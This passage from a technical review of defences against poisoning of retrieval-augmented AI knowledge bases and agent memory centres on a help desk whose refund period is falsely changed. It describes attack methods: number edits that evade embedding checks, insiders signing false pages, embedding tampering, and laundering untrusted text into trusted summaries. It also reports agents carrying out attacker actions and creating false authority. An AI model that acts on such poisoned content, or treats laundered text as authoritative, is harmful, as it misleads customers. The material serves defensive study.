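This cut the ASR to 15.6%, with 86.9% of tasks completed, and cost about one cent per document. The evidence for the improvement is weak because the result was not statistically significant after Pai corrected for seven comparisons. The first step also sent 59% of documents to a plain paraphrase, for which Pai had found no benefit. In the records Pai could analyse, only 42% of planted sentences scored high enough for the strongest rewriting.

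Pai did not test attackers who know how PARSE works, but points out that a command phrased as a fact could get through. If the second step lists the command as a fact, the fourth step makes sure it survives. PARSE would also extract "90 days" as a fact from the forum post about refunds and protect it.

Rewriting also makes exact quotation impossible. A customer who disputes a refund may need the policy's exact words, and replacing "may" with "will" turns a possibility into a promise. An assistant that quotes a rewritten chunk attributes to the firm a sentence the firm never published. Deletion is safer for quotation because the remaining words are original, although a gap can still change their meaning. In one benchmark, CommandSans scored 0.82 for exact matches with the clean originals, where 1 would mean it returned every text unchanged.

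The firm could limit the damage by not rewriting its own policy pages and by marking every altered chunk in the metadata. When a customer needs the exact wording, the software can display the passage from the archived original without passing it through the model.

### Comparing claims with other sources

The firm can recognise a false refund period from its content only by comparing it with the true one. RAGShield, Patil's system for United States tax guidance, does this for dollar amounts and percentages. It breaks each figure into an entity (what the figure is about), an attribute (which case it applies to), a value and a unit.

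Suppose an insider adds a document that raises the standard tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. RAGShield handles it in four steps:

1. It extracts the claim as: standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars.
2. It looks up the same entity, attribute and unit in a registry of claims from other documents, and finds three sources that give $15,000.
3. It divides the number of sources that agree with the new value by the number it found. Here that is 0/3, or 0.
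4. It marks the claim as suspicious and blocks the passage, so the model receives the $15,000 version.

A score above 0.8 would have marked the claim as verified, and a score between 0 and 0.8 as disputed. If the registry holds only one other source, a mismatch still counts as suspicious, but a match leaves the claim unverified. The check takes about seven milliseconds per document.

Patil built RAGShield because defences that compare embeddings miss edits that change only numbers. He altered numbers in 12 passages to make 174 pairs of original and changed text. The pairs' mean cosine similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Patil attributes this to the fact that an embedding is often the average of the vectors of all the tokens in a text. If an edit changes t of the n tokens, the embedding moves by at most (t/n) × B, where B is the largest change in any one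 token's vector. Changing 15 to 65 replaces one token, and the numerical difference between them does not affect this limit.

Patil's proof is less general than the theorem. It assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay the same, but in embedding models each token's vector also depends on its neighbours, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

Patil's headline figure, an average "sensitivity gap" of 1,459, adds little. The proof defines the gap as the change in the value divided by the change in the embedding, so counting in cents instead of dollars would make it 100 times larger. Patil interprets the reported average as a ratio of percentage changes, which would not depend on the currency unit but would still depend on the edits he chose, because a $50,000 change moves the embedding no more than a $1 change does. Neither version can be used to predict how many attacks a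 defence will miss.

### How far the RAGShield results go

For the main test, Patil generated 430 attacks by changing figures in five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. RAGShield detected all of them, while the one embedding-based defence he tested on them missed 81.6%. His abstract says embedding-based defences missed 79–90% of the same attacks, but that range comes from a separate set of 100 attacks on a synthetic collection, for which he had reimplemented three of the four rival defences.

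The perfect score depends heavily on how Patil chose the attacks. RAGShield had extracted 199 distinct kinds of claim from the IRS documents, and he attacked only the 86 that appeared in at least two source passages. Every attack therefore altered a figure that the extractor could already find and that the registry could check against another copy. An attacker could choose one of the other 113, which had no second source to check the change against.

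Extraction relies on about 120 hand-written patterns for entities in government text. Patil reports that RAGShield linked 99.8% of the claims in the IRS documents to an entity. That figure counts any link, correct or not, and when the system finds no entity for a claim, it uses one from a nearby sentence. On 12 short passages with known correct answers, RAGShield found all 25 claims but also extracted five it should not have.

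In a test of seven evasion strategies, 43 of 139 altered claims got through, all because the extractor failed to recognise the figure. Writing a number in words was enough to cause this. Patil argues that such wording also makes a model less likely to repeat the false figure, but he tested answers only with TinyLlama, a very small model. Current models have no trouble with numbers written as words.

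RAGShield's false-positive rate is close to unknown. It raised no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but these contained no government figures for it to check. A fairer test would use genuine tax documents that give different amounts for different years or kinds of taxpayer. Patil provides a calendar of when agencies normally announce new figures, so the system can recognise legitimate updates, but he tried it on only eight cases.

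Agreement also means little unless the sources are independent. Patil defines independent sources as separate publication channels, but in the IRS test two sections of the same publication could count as two sources. If an insider changes the database used to generate the firm's refund page, help articles and email templates, all three will show 90 days. One person with five forum accounts can also outvote the policy page.

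The help desk would do better to name one owner for each important figure. The billing team, for example, could maintain a short table that lists the refund period as 30 days, and the ingestion program could hold any document that gives a different figure. The firm would have to write its own extraction patterns, because Patil's do not cover periods measured in days. It would also have to update the table before publishing a real change to the refund period, or the program would hold the new policy page.

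For edits to existing pages, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text is simpler. The firm already keeps the originals, and the comparison would show 30 becoming 90 however similar the embeddings are. The firm could then require a second employee to approve any change to a number on a policy page. The comparison would not help with a new forum post, which has no earlier version.

### Quarantine for uncertain items

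Many documents will be neither clearly safe nor clearly malicious. The query-time filters that Kumar and Sahaym study have three outcomes: pass, escalate and block. At ingestion, escalating a document means quarantining it. The system stores it outside the searchable index and records which check it failed and why. A reviewer then releases, corrects or rejects it. The reviewer needs to see the conflicting source next to the suspect passage, because without that source a person is no more likely than a detector to notice a plausible false figure.

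To decide which documents to hold, the firm can compare the harm of admitting a poisoned document with the harm of delaying a genuine one. If the first is ρ times the second, the firm should hold any document whose probability of being poisoned is above 1/(1 + ρ). For example, if a false refund rule would do 19 times as much harm as a delayed page, the firm should hold any page with more than a 5% chance of being poisoned.

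The rule works only if the detector's scores behave like probabilities. In 12 of 26 test settings, Kumar and Sahaym found that a threshold chosen this way changed no decisions because the scores had bunched at the two extremes. In another test, they padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words to match the length of the clean documents. Their own detector still ranked most of the poisoned documents above clean ones, with an AUC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at its fixed threshold. Resetting the threshold to flag 5% of clean documents reduced the misses to 32.1%. The firm should therefore set its thresholds on its own documents and check them again when the mix of content changes. Published evaluations are a poor guide to the workload, since 12 of the 21 that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

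The main drawback is the time reviewers need. In the earlier example of 100,000 chunks, the detector would hold about 1,040. At two minutes each, one person would need about 35 hours to review them. The firm could review changes to policy pages first and automatically reject forum posts that nobody has checked within a week. It should not release items automatically when the queue is full, because an attacker could then flood the forum with suspicious posts to get one through.

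Attackers can also use quarantine to keep genuine information out of the index, and Kumar and Sahaym list blocking honest documents as one of an attacker's possible goals. Some genuine pages will trigger the checks even without an attacker. For example, a detector may flag a security notice as an attack because it quotes a malicious instruction to warn customers about it.

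## Recording and authenticating where each chunk came from

A reviewer who takes the refund post out of quarantine can't tell from its wording whether the firm wrote it. The reviewer needs a provenance record, which the ingestion program has to create when it collects the post, because plain text carries no trace of the page it came from. According to RAND's guidance page *Data Provenance*, this tracking typically begins at ingestion.

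### The chunk record

The forum post's record could look like this:

| Field | Value for the forum post | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Customer forum, thread 2207, post 48213 | Find the page again; apply rules to the whole forum |
| Document version | Revision 1 | Know which edit the index holds |
| Author | Forum account "marlow77", identity unverified | Find the account's other posts |
| Writing account | "forum-ingest", a service account | Know whose credentials put the chunk in the index |
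| Ingestion batch | Forum run 2 of 3 December 2026 | Withdraw everything collected in one run |
| Time | Posted 2 December, 21:14; indexed 3 December, 02:05 | Work out how long users were exposed |
| Hash of raw text | Begins 9f2c71 | Match the chunk to the archived original |
| Hash of cleaned text | Begins 41b70a | Detect later changes to the stored text |
| Sanitiser version | 3.2 | Find chunks to clean again after a fix |
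| Embedding model | Name and version | Recompute the embedding; avoid comparing embeddings from different models |
| Parent document | Post 48213, chunk 1 of 1 | Find the other chunks from the same document |
| Trust class | Customer post, unreviewed | Tell filters and the model what kind of source it is |

The author is whoever wrote the words, and the writing account is the account that put them in the index. For the forum post, the author is a customer and the writing account belongs to the firm's own software. When an employee edits the refund page, the page may name the billing team as its author, while the writing account identifies the employee. The program should take both names from authenticated logins where it can, because an attacker can type "Billing team" into the author property of a Word or PDF file.

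A fixed rule should assign each chunk's trust class based only on its source. If a model chose the class after processing the text, a sentence presented as official policy might raise the class.

The record takes up little space. Two SHA-256 hashes take 64 bytes and a signature in the common Ed25519 format takes another 64, so the hashes and signatures for 100,000 chunks need about 13 megabytes. The firm can store most of the other fields once per document.

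### What hashes and signatures prove

To check a chunk, a program hashes the stored text and compares the result with the hash in the record. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models locally, points out that the security of this check depends on how the checker obtained the expected hash. If the text and its hash sit in the same database, anyone who can write to the database can replace both.

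A digital signature lets people detect changes to a chunk's provenance record. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. The signing program uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the record. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. An intruder who changes the record cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key.

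The signature has to cover every field. If it covered only the text, an intruder could change a chunk's trust class from "customer post" to "official policy" without invalidating the signature. The system also has to check signatures when it retrieves chunks, since a check at ingestion can't detect changes made afterwards.

What a valid signature proves depends on who signed:

| Signer | What the signature proves | What remains unknown |
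|---|---|---|
| A vendor, for its manual | Someone with the vendor's key signed exactly this file | Whether the manual is correct |
| A billing editor, for the refund page | Someone with the editor's key signed this version | Whether 30 days is the real rule |
| The ingestion program, for the forum post | The program's key signed this text with this address and time | Who the customer is, and whether the claim is true |

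In each case, the signature establishes origin and integrity, provided that nobody has stolen the key. It doesn't establish that the content is true, so the false refund post will have a valid signature from the ingestion program. But nobody without the key can later pass the post off as a policy page.

If a vendor doesn't sign its manuals, the ingestion program can sign only a record of what it fetched. A fault in that program would produce wrong records with valid signatures. The security firm Trail of Bits reported four problems in an open-source RAG chatbot, whose possible consequences included poisoned output and inaccurate ingestion (*Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, 2024).

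Signing each chunk separately does not reveal when a chunk has been deleted or replaced with an older version. An intruder could restore last year's refund rule, for example, because the old page still has a valid signature. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies signed packages of text that update RAG systems on offline devices. Its design uses version numbers that can only increase and a transparency log, which is a public or shared list of signed changes that makes later tampering evident. The firm could do the same by signing a numbered list of all current chunks each time it updates the index.

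### Signing each step

The refund page changes form several times between the firm's website and the index, so a signature on the original file does not match the chunk. Software developers have the same problem when they test and build source code before it reaches users. One solution is in-toto, an open framework in which whoever carries out a step signs a statement about it. A user can then check that the expected steps produced the file they received.

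*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the format. Each statement has one or more subjects (the items it is about), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). For the refund page, the statements could run as follows:

1. The crawler signs the hash of the raw page, with its address and the time of collection.
2. The sanitiser signs the hash of the cleaned text, and gives the raw hash as its input and 3.2 as its version.
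3. A billing editor signs an approval of the cleaned text.
4. The indexing program signs each chunk's record, and gives the hash of the approved text as its input.

A checker works backwards from the chunk. At each step it confirms that the signer had permission to do that job and that the input hash matches the output of the step before. If someone altered the text between cleaning and indexing, the hashes would not match.

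One item can collect several statements over its life. *Kettle* (2026) describes this for software, where code reviews, test results and vulnerability scans all use the same outer format. The firm could therefore add a second review months later without changing the earlier records. It would probably have to define its own predicate types for cleaning and chunking.

With Sigstore, a related signing service, staff don't have to manage long-lived keys. It issues short-lived keys tied to identities people already have, such as a work login, and records the signatures in a transparency log.

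Even a complete provenance chain proves only that its signers made certain claims, not that the claims are true. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such statements as automatic proof of human authority or system safety. For example, an approval signature shows that somebody used the editor's key, but that person may not have opened the page.

### Embeddings that do not match their text

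The search uses each chunk's embedding, so a harmless, correctly signed text with the wrong embedding can still appear in results for questions it does not answer. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes VectorPin, a format for signing an embedding together with a hash of its source text and the name of the model that produced it. A checker can then tell a changed embedding from a changed text or a substituted model. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin fails if an attacker steals the key or signs a malicious embedding at ingestion.

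Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied that remaining case, in which the signer is the attacker. The obvious check is to recompute the embedding from the text and accept the supplied one if they are close enough. Some tolerance seems necessary because different computers produce slightly different numbers for the same text. The two researchers worked out how much manipulation this tolerance allows.

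For a question whose correct chunk ranks first, let θ_g be the angle between the question's embedding and that chunk's, and θ_c the angle to the nearest competing chunk. The margin is m = θ_c − θ_g. If the checker accepts any cosine similarity of at least τ, an attacker can turn the competing embedding by up to arccos τ, so the question is exposed when

m < arccos τ

For example, τ = 0.999 allows a turn of about 2.6 degrees. If the correct chunk is 40 degrees from the question and a competing chunk is 42 degrees away, the attacker can reverse their order. An operator can measure these margins from unaltered embeddings and a log of past questions, without running a test attack.

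Margins were small in all five text collections that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested. A tolerance based on the difference between a small embedding model's full-precision and compressed versions left 98–100% of the questions exposed. In a test on a small computer running a local model, an attack within that tolerance cut correct answers from 75% to 39%. Even an idealised tolerance, just wide enough for rounding error, exposed up to 5.5% of questions, though at most 1.2% once they excluded exact duplicate documents. These percentages count questions that an attacker could affect one at a time, and a single altered index would not affect them all.

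In their remedy, the checker compares compressed codes under strict rules, then replaces the supplied codes with its own. This method accepted every honestly computed embedding in their samples on three types of computer. The help desk could more easily compute every embedding itself and ignore any that a supplier sends. That is slow on a small device, where 950 passages took about 29 minutes, but it is an ordinary part of ingestion on a server.

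### Chunks with more than one author

All these records depend on each chunk having one origin. Suppose the firm's refund page has customer comments underneath, and the chunker cuts the page every 1,000 characters. One chunk may then contain the last paragraph of the policy and the first comment. 8kSec, a security training firm, warns that splitting by character count can disguise the origin of poisoned text in this way.

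No single trust class is correct for a chunk that contains both official policy and a customer's comment. Labelling it official gives the comment the policy's authority, while labelling it a customer post makes the system discount the policy, which an attacker could cause just by commenting. If the firm can't divide the chunk, assigning the lowest class of any contributor is safer, but it shouldn't be the normal method.

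The better solution is to split at changes of author before splitting by length. Many chunkers repeat the end of one chunk at the start of the next, so that a sentence near the boundary keeps its context. This overlap must not cross from one author to another. Within one author's text, the overlap can put the same poisoned sentence in several chunks, and the firm will need the parent-document field to find them all.

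In a comment thread, each comment should be its own chunk, with its own author and time and a link to the comment it answers. A short reply such as "Yes, that still works" is useless alone, so the system can follow the link to fetch the earlier comment and show it as a separate item with its own label.

Quotations are harder to attribute. A support agent might quote a customer's claim that refunds last 90 days and then correct it. The firm can reasonably store the reply as one chunk under the agent's name, as long as the text-cleaning step keeps the quotation marks or HTML tags that mark the quote. Without them, the customer's claim looks like the agent's own statement.

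A single sentence on a wiki page can have several authors. The account that made the latest edit may have only corrected a comma, so naming it as the author of the page is misleading. Line-by-line revision histories are more informative, but they attribute only the words that survive. If someone deletes "not" from "refunds are not available after 30 days", the history still attributes every remaining word to the original, trusted author.

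For this reason, the firm should assign trust to a reviewed revision of a wiki page. The record lists the revision and the person who approved it, and the index keeps that revision until someone approves a newer one. This delays genuine corrections until a reviewer approves them. The firm can index an unreviewed wiki page under a lower trust class and list the contributing accounts.

### An insider with a valid key

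Patil states the limit of signature checking as Proposition 1 of the RAGShield paper. Let D be a defence that verifies signatures without examining what documents claim. Then there is an insider A with valid signing credentials for whom

ASR(A, D) = ASR(A, no defence)

The insider who changes 30 days to 90 signs the altered page with their own valid key. D checks only whether the signature fits the page and the key, so it admits the page. The index then holds what it would have held without D, so the system gives the same wrong answers.

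Stronger cryptography would not help, because the insider does not forge anything. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis encountered the same problem in practice in their earlier work, when a poisoned package with valid signatures passed every check.

The proposition is only that an insider can defeat the check if the system accepts their key for the document in question. It doesn't cover outsiders, and Patil keeps signature checks in RAGShield to block unsigned and forged documents. Patil's comparison of RAGShield's components leaves these checks out, so how much they contribute is unknown.

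Key scoping limits which chunks each key can sign, so fewer insiders can sign a false version of any given page. The forum crawler's key could be valid only for chunks in the "customer post" class, and a billing editor's key only for billing pages. In the packages that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe, a content key can add new chunks, but changing an existing chunk requires signatures from several editors. If the firm required two of its three billing editors to sign each change to the refund page, one dishonest editor could not publish the 90-day version, though two working together could. The rule would also delay urgent corrections when two editors are away.

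Permission to add chunks needs limits too. An insider who can't edit the refund page might publish a new help article that gives the wrong refund period. The correct page would remain in the index, but the model could answer from either source because both would look official.

**Review** by a second employee who has the billing team's table adds the content check that D lacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists separation of duties and approval workflows among the controls for insiders, along with audit logs, access control and key management.

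**Revocation** limits the damage once the firm discovers the poisoning. The firm cancels the insider's key, searches the records for everything that key signed, and withdraws or reviews those chunks and any text derived from them. It should take signing dates from a log the insider cannot edit, because someone with a valid key can sign a record with a false date. The log also identifies the key used to make the change, which may deter some insiders, but it doesn't protect customers until somebody notices the problem.

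Patil argues that an attacker would have to defeat signatures, the comparison of figures across sources and the calendar of expected updates all at once, and multiplies the probabilities of defeating each. This assumes the three probabilities are independent, but one billing employee might hold a signing key, maintain the database behind several pages and know when the next policy change is due. The real probability could therefore be much higher than Patil's estimate.

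### What products and guidance provide

Commercial RAG services can usually show where an answer came from, but they don't authenticate the stored text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI, using documentation dated 22 May 2026. All four offered source citations for retrieved material, but none offered cryptographic provenance for the collections being searched.

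A citation lets a customer open a cited forum post and see that a stranger wrote it. But the citation doesn't show whether the stored chunk still matches the page, and the model may attach the wrong citation to a sentence. Ansari rated retrieval logging and citations against twelve combinations of attacker role and capability. They were adequate against none, partly effective against four and inadequate against two. The other six did not apply.

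Wanger's survey of vendor documentation for vector databases covered Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and the FAISS software library. None had a built-in way to check the integrity of embeddings or attest their provenance. Wanger developed VectorPin and so has an interest in this finding, but it agrees with Ansari's. The survey covers only built-in features, and operators can add signed records to the metadata and write code to check them.

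The best-known guidance is *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. It says that poisoned data can come from insiders and unverified data providers, among others. It recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, tagging and classifying the contents of the knowledge base, regularly auditing its integrity, and keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It doesn't specify a record format or say who should sign what. The help desk indexes a public forum, so it can't accept only trusted sources and has to depend more on tagging.

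OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August, with the category still included and ranked ninth out of ten. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the category covers poisoned retrieval results and leaks between customers who share a database. A firm choosing a RAG service could ask the vendor whether each chunk is stored with its source and the account that wrote it, whether customers can export those records, and whether the service can reject a chunk at retrieval if its signature fails verification.

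## Carrying trust labels through summaries, graphs and agent memory

The provenance record of the forum post protects customers only while the post's text stays in its own chunk. Suppose the help-desk assistant writes a digest of common refund questions every night and stores it in the index. One night it draws on both the policy page and the forum post, and the digest states that customers have 90 days to claim a refund. Because the assistant wrote the digest using the firm's account, a rule that assigns trust by source will class it as the firm's own material, giving the false claim more authority than the forum post it came from.

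Researchers call this laundering. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how it happens in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks and often keep notes between sessions. An agent may rewrite text from a web page as a note that looks like the user's preference or a confirmed procedure. The rewriting can remove every phrase an instruction detector would recognise.

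False authority can also arise in agent memory without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested several models that write memory notes, and all of them created false authority in every domain, including finance and cybersecurity. When two different acting models used the same notes, their rates of unauthorised actions differed by less than one percentage point in each domain. A firm therefore can't rely on a better acting model to correct the problem, and has to control what it stores.

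### The least-trusted-input rule

The basic rule is that derived text is no more trusted than its least trusted input. Suppose the firm numbers its trust classes 0 for policy pages, 1 for vendor manuals and 2 for customer posts. If P is the set of texts in the prompt when the model writes a new text c, then

class(c) = max class(p), for all p in P

The prompt for the refund digest contained a policy page (class 0) and a customer post (class 2), so the digest is class 2. The ingestion program, not the model, should calculate the class. Every text in the prompt counts, even one the model seems to have ignored, because nobody can reliably tell which texts influenced the wording. The same rule applies to tool output, so if the assistant sends a forum post to a translation service, the translation is also class 2.

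The drawback of this rule is that summaries drift towards the lowest class. Suppose one chunk in ten is a customer post and each digest draws on ten chunks chosen at random. About 65% of the digests will include at least one customer post and so fall into class 2. If the assistant then condenses ten digests into an overview, almost every overview will be class 2. A filter that restricts refund answers to class 0 sources would exclude all of this class 2 material, including the accurate parts.

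The firm can slow the drift by having the assistant summarise policy pages and forum posts in separate runs, but this does not help with a digest meant to compare the two.

### Weighted links in MemLineage

Weighted attribution tries to reduce the drift by estimating how much each input influenced the new text and ignoring the weak influences. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built this into a defence for agent memory. Each entry has a signed record with these fields:

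| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Writer | The user, agent, tool or outside source that wrote the entry |
| Two hashes | One of the original data, one of the prompt at the time of writing |
| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3 |
| Parents and weights | The earlier entries that were in the prompt, each with a weight from 0 to 1 |
| Time and nonce | When the writer created the entry, and a random value that makes the record unique |
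| Signature | The writer's signature over all the other fields |

Level 0 (Trusted) is for the user's own prompts and entries the user has authorised. Level 3 (External) is for web pages, third-party documents and similar material. Levels 1 and 2 are for text that a model derived from trusted and untrusted parents respectively. MemLineage calculates the level of a new entry c as

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

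where w(p, c) is the parent's weight and τ is a threshold. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the refund digest has the policy page as a parent at level 0 and the forum post at level 3, and τ is 0.3. If the forum post has a weight of 0.4, the digest gets level 3. If its weight is 0.2, the digest gets level 0, the same as the policy page.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways of setting the weights. The simplest gives every entry in the prompt a weight of 1, which reproduces the least-trusted-input rule. In the second, another model scores how much each parent influenced the text. The third uses the model's internal attention values, so it works only with models whose internals the operator can inspect. Ouyang and Hou leave the evaluation of this third method to future work.

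The system then uses the records as follows:

1. When the agent writes an entry, the software lists the entries it has just retrieved as parents, calculates the trust level, signs the record and adds it to a log that shows any later change.
2. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and the log, and drops the entry if either check fails.
3. It puts the remaining entries into the prompt, each marked with its trust level.
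4. If the model proposes a sensitive action, such as sending money or email, a gate checks which entries supplied the important details. It can refuse the action if any of them is at level 2 or 3, or ask the user.

The gate can also repair an action. If a payment's recipient came from an untrusted note and a trusted bill lists a different one, the gate uses the recipient from the bill.

MemLineage lets the model use untrusted entries in ordinary answers. At the help desk, it could stop the assistant from paying a refund based on the digest, but the assistant could still tell customers that they have 90 days. To prevent that, the firm would also have to use the trust level when it selects chunks for an answer.

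### How long a weighted label survives

If a chain of summaries starts with an untrusted text and every link's weight exceeds the threshold τ, the last summary is untrusted too. Ouyang and Hou prove this by induction, because each such link passes the untrusted level to the next entry. The guarantee fails if any link's weight is τ or lower.

They simulated a scoring model that becomes less confident at each step, with the weight of step k equal to 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1). A threshold of 0.5 loses the untrusted label at the third step, where the weight is 0.44, and a threshold of 0.3 loses it at the fifth, where the weight is 0.22. Raising the threshold reduces drift but makes labels easier to lose. The weights came from a script, so these results show how the rule behaves but not how quickly a real scoring model would lose confidence.

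If no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage assigns level 0, so an attacker who can lower the scores, for example with text aimed at the scoring model, can get a poisoned summary classed as trusted. The same happens if the software fails to record the untrusted parent. Ouyang and Hou confirmed that both methods got past the default settings, as did a chain of five summaries. Stricter settings stopped all three, but the setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent also refused a legitimate action based on a reminder the user had stored directly.

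### What the MemLineage tests measured

The main test compared MemLineage with no defence and with signatures alone on three scripted attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider adds an entry without a registered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Poison arrives by a permitted route and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises poisoned text and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

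These tests check that the mechanism works, with one fixed outcome per cell. MemLineage used its simplest setting, where every parent has a weight of 1. The results therefore support the least-trusted-input rule combined with a gate, but provide no evidence that weighted attribution is safe.

A second test resembles the refund digest more closely. An agent retrieved an outside vendor's document and stored a summary under the user's key, then retrieved only the summary in a later session. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and had no recorded parent, whereas MemLineage kept it linked to the vendor's document. When Ouyang and Hou ran this test with the live model gpt-5.3-codex, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

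MemLineage also tests its gate in six of AgentDojo's banking tests. With no defence, only one of the six attacks succeeded against a current model. With the agent set to trust instructions in tool output, all six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none with it. When the bad payments were refused, the agent completed two of its six legitimate tasks. Repairing the payments instead raised this to four, but the correct payment details came from the benchmark's answers, and a real bank's system would have to supply and authenticate them.

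Blanket labelling can block legitimate actions. In 13 further cases, the user wanted a legitimate action, but the prompt mixed trusted and untrusted text. A gate that refused whenever the prompt contained untrusted text allowed none of the 13 actions. A gate that separately checked the source of each detail, such as a payee or an amount, allowed or repaired nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. Most of the usefulness therefore came from checking individual details, without making the labels more lenient. Checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took a negligible amount of time, about 0.7 milliseconds.

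### Fixing the label when text arrives

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that information's authority should depend only on where it originally came from. The software assigns text an origin based on the channel it arrived through, such as an authenticated login or a web download. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted, however harmless it looks.

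Louck identifies three ways that untrusted information can pass as trusted. An agent can summarise untrusted text in its own words. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker supplied, as when the help desk's ticket search returns a customer's message. An attacker can also plant the same claim several times to fake agreement. In Louck's system, untrusted information can lead to a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the information or the user approves that exact action. Each approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once.

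In tests on eight models, laundered attacks succeeded in 68% of runs, both with no defence and with a defence that scored content. The rate was 47% with a lineage defence modelled on MemLineage and zero with Louck's own system. All the defences allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, but Louck's system required the user to approve legitimate actions that nobody else had confirmed.

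A stricter version of the lineage defence, which treated unclear origins as untrusted, cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero. The success rate of attacks through trusted tools stayed at 74%, and the defence also refused every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

Louck uses a formal model to argue that no defence based on content or lineage can be safe against laundering. The result applies to systems that infer a text's origin from its wording or from links an attacker can break. Louck accepts that lineage records would work if they carried the original label forward unchanged, as the least-trusted-input rule does. Louck's comparison also shows less about rival products than it seems to. *PerMIT* (2026), which describes another memory defence, points out that one of Louck's baselines treated all retrieved memory as trusted, so its failure doesn't show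 that every system of that type would fail.

Louck's guarantee depends on correct initial labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the software will label the tool's output as trusted. The guarantee also covers only consequential actions, and Louck reports that poisoned memories still biased ordinary answers under every defence tested.

An origin label can't show that something is missing either. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studies agents that shorten long conversations to save space, and found that binding text to its origin still lets through a conversation in which one of the user's messages has been left out or moved. If a customer asks for a refund and then limits the request to one item, a summary could omit the second message while correctly attributing every remaining word to the customer. The paper's check requires the user's complete messages,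 in order, before allowing an action.

### Labels lost in a knowledge graph

Some RAG systems also build a knowledge graph, a network of the people, things and rules named in the documents. LightRAG, an open-source example, uses a model to extract these entities and the relationships between them. It writes a short description of each, often merging statements from several documents. It then retrieves these descriptions alongside ordinary chunks.

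He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested LightRAG on official guidance to the UK building regulations, using 150 questions. With five planted passages per question, an attack on the text changed the answers to 33 questions, and one aimed at the graph changed 22. Three defences were then tested on 72 questions poisoned by the graph attack, each asked three times:

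| Defence | ASR | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Manifest filter on chunks | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Check of graph relationships against known figures | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Check of each answer against its cited text | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| All three | 0% | About 80% | 16.7% |

The manifest was a list of approved documents with their hashes. The filter scored chunks from any other document so low that none of the planted chunks reached the model. This filter was the only defence that made the system both safer and more useful. The zero in the last row came largely from the system refusing to answer.

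Five poisoned answers still got past the manifest filter, and none of them cited a planted chunk. In six recorded prompts, three for each of two questions with the same kind of failure, the false claim was always in the entity or relationship descriptions and never in the chunks. The descriptions had no record of which documents they came from, so the filter could not check them.

A test with a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance showed how much text could take this route. The amendment was in the index but not on the manifest, so the filter should have excluded it. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when it was on the manifest and three when it was absent from the index. For 16 of the questions, the amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace. That wording reached the prompt through the graph descriptions for 14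 of them and through chunks for none.

These 14 cases show that a document can be excluded as a source of chunks while most of its relevant content still reaches the model. The thesis therefore recommends applying the manifest before indexing, so that unapproved documents never enter the graph, and giving the descriptions their own provenance. The cases involved a legitimate document, so they don't measure how often poisoning succeeds.

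For the help desk, each description would need to list its source chunks and be labelled with the class of the least trusted one. A merged description of "refund period" would then fall to class 2 as soon as one forum post contributed to it. The firm could avoid that by storing a separate description for each trust class, so that the one based on the policy keeps its class.

The thesis also tested three fabricated amendment notices. All 18 answers repeated the false figure and presented the amendment as current, but none counted as a successful attack because they also included the correct figure, which they described as superseded. A forum post claiming that "the refund period changed to 90 days this month" could mislead the help desk in the same way.

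### Agent memory and copies of poison

Agent memory is harder to control than a nightly digest because the agent keeps adding to it as it works. OWASP (2025) published a separate list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025, and entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead describes the risk as attacker-controlled content that a system keeps trusting.

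One example is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer downloaded a project and approved installing the packages it needed, which is a routine step. Malicious content then spread from the project to the agent's stored memory and to settings that applied to every other project. Claude Code also placed stored memories in its system prompt, which is reserved for the most trusted instructions, so the malicious text had more authority than its origin justified. Anthropic fixed this by removing user memories from the system prompt.

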